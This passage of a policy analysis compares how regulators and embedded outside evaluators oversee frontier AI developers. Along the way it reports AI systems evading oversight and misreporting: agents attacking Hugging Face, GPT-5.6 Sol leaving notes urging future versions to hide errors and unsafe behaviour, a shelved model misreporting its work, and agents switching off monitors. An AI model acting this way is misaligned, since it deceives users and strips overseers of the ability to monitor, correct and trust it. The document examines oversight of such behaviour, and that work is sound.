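Under that chapter, a developer gives the AI Office a report on each of its most capable models. The report describes the model, the risks the developer assessed, the safeguards and the results of any external evaluation. Developers must use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have looked early and found nobody qualified. The regulator therefore receives the developer's own analysis, which neither CAISI nor the British institute is known to have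 a right to see. But the main deadline is still tied to release, since the report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market.

The code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The five-day category fits the events of 2026 much better than California's definitions do, because it doesn't require an injury. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so it would have had until 25 July to tell the AI Office, if the code covered the models involved. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale and was probably covered if European customers could buy it. Whether the code covered the research prototype that did most of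 the damage is a much harder legal question, because the prototype was never meant for release.

### Does the AI Act cover a model nobody can buy?

Pistillo calls the question open and sets out the arguments on both sides. The answer matters in practice because OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did.

The Act covers companies that put an AI *system* into service in the EU, which it defines to include supplying a system for the company's own use there. It could therefore cover an internal coding agent running in a Paris office, even if the agent has no customers. The Act also covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and foreign companies whose systems produce output used in the EU. This last provision might cover an agent in San Francisco that writes code for a product sold in Germany.

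The code's reports concern general-purpose *models*, however, and the Act's duties for those begin when a developer places a model on the market. Under recital 97, an explanatory passage, a developer who builds its own model into a system it puts into service should count as having placed the model on the market. But the recital excludes purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. An agent that only sorts a developer's own test results could arguably fall within this exclusion, though an agent that writes much of the software behind a commercial chatbot is harder to exclude.

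Two exemptions add to the uncertainty. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models made and used solely for scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market or goes into service. A developer could describe nearly everything its engineers do as research and development. A regulator could reply that using a system to run payroll is not research, and that the exemption for early testing ends once staff rely on the system for ordinary work. Pistillo suggests reading the scope rules and the exemptions as complementary, so that neither makes the other meaningless.

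The code's drafters evidently had internal use in mind. The safety chapter lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of serious risk, and a developer would most naturally use that ability inside the company. This supports a broad reading of the rules, but a voluntary code cannot extend the Act's scope. Until a regulator or court decides, a developer can reasonably argue that it need not report on a model it never intends to sell.

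### How much access is enough?

The code requires developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not precisely define the term. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access that they think match the code's different standards.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | When it might suit |
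|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Ask questions and read the answers | Minimal | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| AL2, "grey-box" | See some of the internals, such as the probabilities of different words | Substantial | Releases with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3, "white-box" | See all of the internals and retrain the model for tests | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the results |

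Outside evaluators may get no time to test a model before release, less than a week, or more than 20 business days (about four weeks). Longer periods let them design tests for the particular model and repeat any that go wrong, but take up more staff time at the developer and may delay the launch.

The paper's one actual figure for government testing comes from 2025, when the British institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is shorter than the lightest round in the institute's pilot scheme. Rushed tests remained a problem in 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards, but that the institute could not properly verify the final version.

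For warning signs, the most useful part of the proposal is the information supplied with the model, which Charnock and colleagues say includes training data, internal evaluation results and details of safeguards. They were writing about dangerous capabilities before deployment, so their examples leave out incident logs from staff use, though "comprehensive information" could reasonably include them.

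Developers object that wider access could leak trade secrets or help someone steal or misuse a model. An evaluator who works for several companies might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The paper proposes borrowing precautions from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, rooms where auditors read documents on site, and records of every file they open. It concludes that such precautions can probably contain the risks. OpenAI's agreements include some of these precautions.

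### Four groups inside OpenAI

Private evaluators have often worked under restrictive terms. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received the final checkpoint, the model's raw reasoning, and a version without safeguards. But it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its public post.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argues that this kind of testing comes too late, pointing out that the problems behind the Hugging Face breach arose long before any final checkpoint existed. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm. A tester with only a copy of the model can't examine those procedures.

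An embedded evaluator works inside the company for a longer period, with access to internal models, data and staff. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic made a similar pledge. Ten days later, OpenAI published principles for this work, which include giving the company time to address findings before they are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI announced four agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

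| Group | What it examines | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's controls | Selected internal models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour | Two reports, after possible redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, monitoring records for that run | Findings, after redactions |
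| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts | A report on released models only, after possible redactions |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Lessons from the work as it progresses |

Apollo has the broadest brief. It is sending six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for attempts at subversion in training, tests and staff use, and examine whether a model's reasoning would reveal them. In a recent example of what they might find, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes for future versions of itself during training, advising them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.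 An evaluator who saw only the finished model would probably never find those notes.

METR's assignment is narrower. It can set its own priorities within the one training run and request experiments, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was smaller than METR had proposed. METR wanted to survey misbehaviour broadly and to have access to code and computing systems comparable to an employee's. A second METR project, on monitoring, still had no agreed scope in November. Even so, the monitoring records are closer to the developer's own incident log than anything else in these agreements, and METR will be able to compare them with the behaviour it finds on its own.

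Transluce assesses OpenAI's tests more than its models. A company might, for example, test a model for deception with 200 questions about the model's instructions but never check whether it lies about finished work. Transluce can look for such gaps because it will see the tests, their results and the safety case, a company's written argument that a model is safe enough to use. The pilot assessment was due to begin in early December and last six weeks. OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer assessment for early 2027 that would also cover how test results influence release decisions.

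Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make models safer, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. It may well improve safety, but the people who built the model will be the first to learn of any warning signs Goodfire finds.

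### Who can say no

OpenAI controls much of what the groups see. It may withhold information from Apollo for security reasons, to protect intellectual property, or because sharing is technically infeasible, but not merely because the information is unflattering. It also approves the people Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

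Access to staff is also limited. Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. An engineer worried about a model would be more likely to say so there than in a formal evaluation report.

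Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions over lunch that a model switched off its monitor twice last week, Apollo can ask OpenAI to confirm this and search the records it has access to. If OpenAI declines and Apollo finds nothing in the records, it can tell readers only that OpenAI refused to confirm something and how this limits its conclusions. Readers would not learn that the missing information involved a monitor.

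The most important restriction on Transluce concerns models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that its staff will see at least one such model but may not publish results about it. If they had examined GPT-6.1 Astra under these terms after OpenAI shelved it, they could not have told the public how often it misreported its work. They will give their complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. Findings about an internal model can therefore reach people senior to the staff who run it, but those people are still part of OpenAI.

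thezvi points out that none of the four groups is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. This is a substantial gap, because an assessment of the models or the monitor might not reveal a mistake like the decision to let the hacking test continue after the June alert.

### Employee-like access?

Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher who had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. The company had by then dismissed Korbak and two colleagues. One of those colleagues, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access that Altman had, in effect, already promised in public.

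The former employees' account fits the published terms, though they may have a grievance. According to thezvi, OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing them concerned improper sharing of information during outside safety work. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make approved employees more cautious about volunteering information an assessor hasn't asked for.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) goes further, arguing that an investigation isn't independent if its subject controls so much of what the investigators examine. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the objection does not depend on its motives. In response to the broader criticism, OpenAI said that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees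 outside the approved list.

The agreements are still a considerable improvement on what came before. METR and another outside researcher had a total of six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face breach. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered far worse than a human researcher's. Apollo's four months should give people time to read more of the evidence themselves.

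Anthropic made its pledge first and, according to thezvi, promised employee-level access. It is unclear whether Anthropic has since signed agreements on those terms. In November, four outside groups could check OpenAI's promise against written conditions. Checking Anthropic's promise the same way would require its conditions to be public.

### Compared with government testing

The table applies the four questions to each arrangement. The answers for the legal reports describe what the rules provide for, because it is unclear how well companies have followed them.

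| | Access to the model? | Does the finding reach them? | Can they act? | Does the public learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute and CAISI | Mostly near release | Mainly what they observe, though Anthropic shared known safeguard weaknesses in 2025 | They can advise the developer and warn other agencies | Sometimes in Britain, rarely in the United States |
| California's SB 53 | No | Summaries and the most serious incidents | The attorney general can seek penalties for breaking the law | Only in combined, anonymised form |
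| EU code and AI Act | The AI Office can demand it | Developer's reports, with doubts over internal models | The AI Office can fine companies and restrict models | Mostly no |
| OpenAI's assessors | Yes, including some internal models | Within the agreed scope | They can advise OpenAI, and Transluce can go to a board committee | In redacted reports |

The embedded assessors do best on the second question. METR will see monitoring records from training, and Apollo will look at behaviour that OpenAI's systems flagged. No public account shows that a government tester has received either kind of material. But the assessors have no legal authority, and the published terms of Transluce's pilot do not mention a way to take an urgent finding to a government.

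The legal reports have the opposite strengths to government testing. A Californian official may know very little about how a model cheats, and the emergency office doesn't test models at all. But a developer that conceals a reportable incident breaks the law, whereas one that withholds information from a government tester is at worst uncooperative.

The private agreements are also surprisingly open, with published terms covering how long Transluce will stay, who pays for what and which results it cannot publish. Neither the British institute nor CAISI is known to have published comparable terms. Transluce and Apollo can also disclose how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions. If government reports included the same information, readers could tell when a reassuring result came from testers who had only four days and no logs.

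### When the company can end the arrangement

The main objection to private evaluators is that a company can restrict their access or decline to renew it. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, which removes one source of pressure. But Transluce hopes for broader access in 2027, which may make it hesitate to publish a harsh report. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in at least one of the four groups. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

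Government testers have a version of the same problem, as the interruption of autumn 2026 showed, but the British institute has public funding and will survive if OpenAI stops working with it. A small research group whose reputation depends on access to the leading companies would lose more if that access ended.

The right to describe restrictions partly addresses this problem. If OpenAI refuses to show Transluce a set of transcripts, Transluce can report the refusal, which makes it harder for OpenAI to narrow access quietly. This works only while the pilot lasts, because OpenAI could choose not to invite an evaluator back. A legal duty would be firmer. According to Reuters, some American legislators have proposed that developers of the most powerful models submit them for independent security audits. A company might still choose its auditor, but it could not refuse to have one. Such a law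 would help expose more warning signs if the audit covered internal models and incident records as well as security.

### When only officials can read the reports

Confidential legal reports have a different weakness. If a developer tells California that its agents have learned to switch off monitoring, other developers with the same problem may hear nothing about it until a combined report appears the following year. Even that report may reveal only that several companies had incidents.

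As with government testing, confidentiality may make companies more candid. A report filed within 15 days will often contain mistakes, but officials can still act on it. An early report to California might have led someone to contact Hugging Face in July 2026, although this assumes that the emergency office would have understood the report's significance within a few days.

Officials could also issue short public notices based on these reports, as CAISI could for its test findings. Other developers could then search their own logs for the same behaviour without waiting for the yearly account.

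SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if they tell the state attorney general or federal authorities about a substantial danger to the public, whether or not the company decides to report it. An OpenAI engineer who is not on Apollo's approved list must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with Apollo's team, but could lawfully take a sufficiently serious concern straight to the attorney general.
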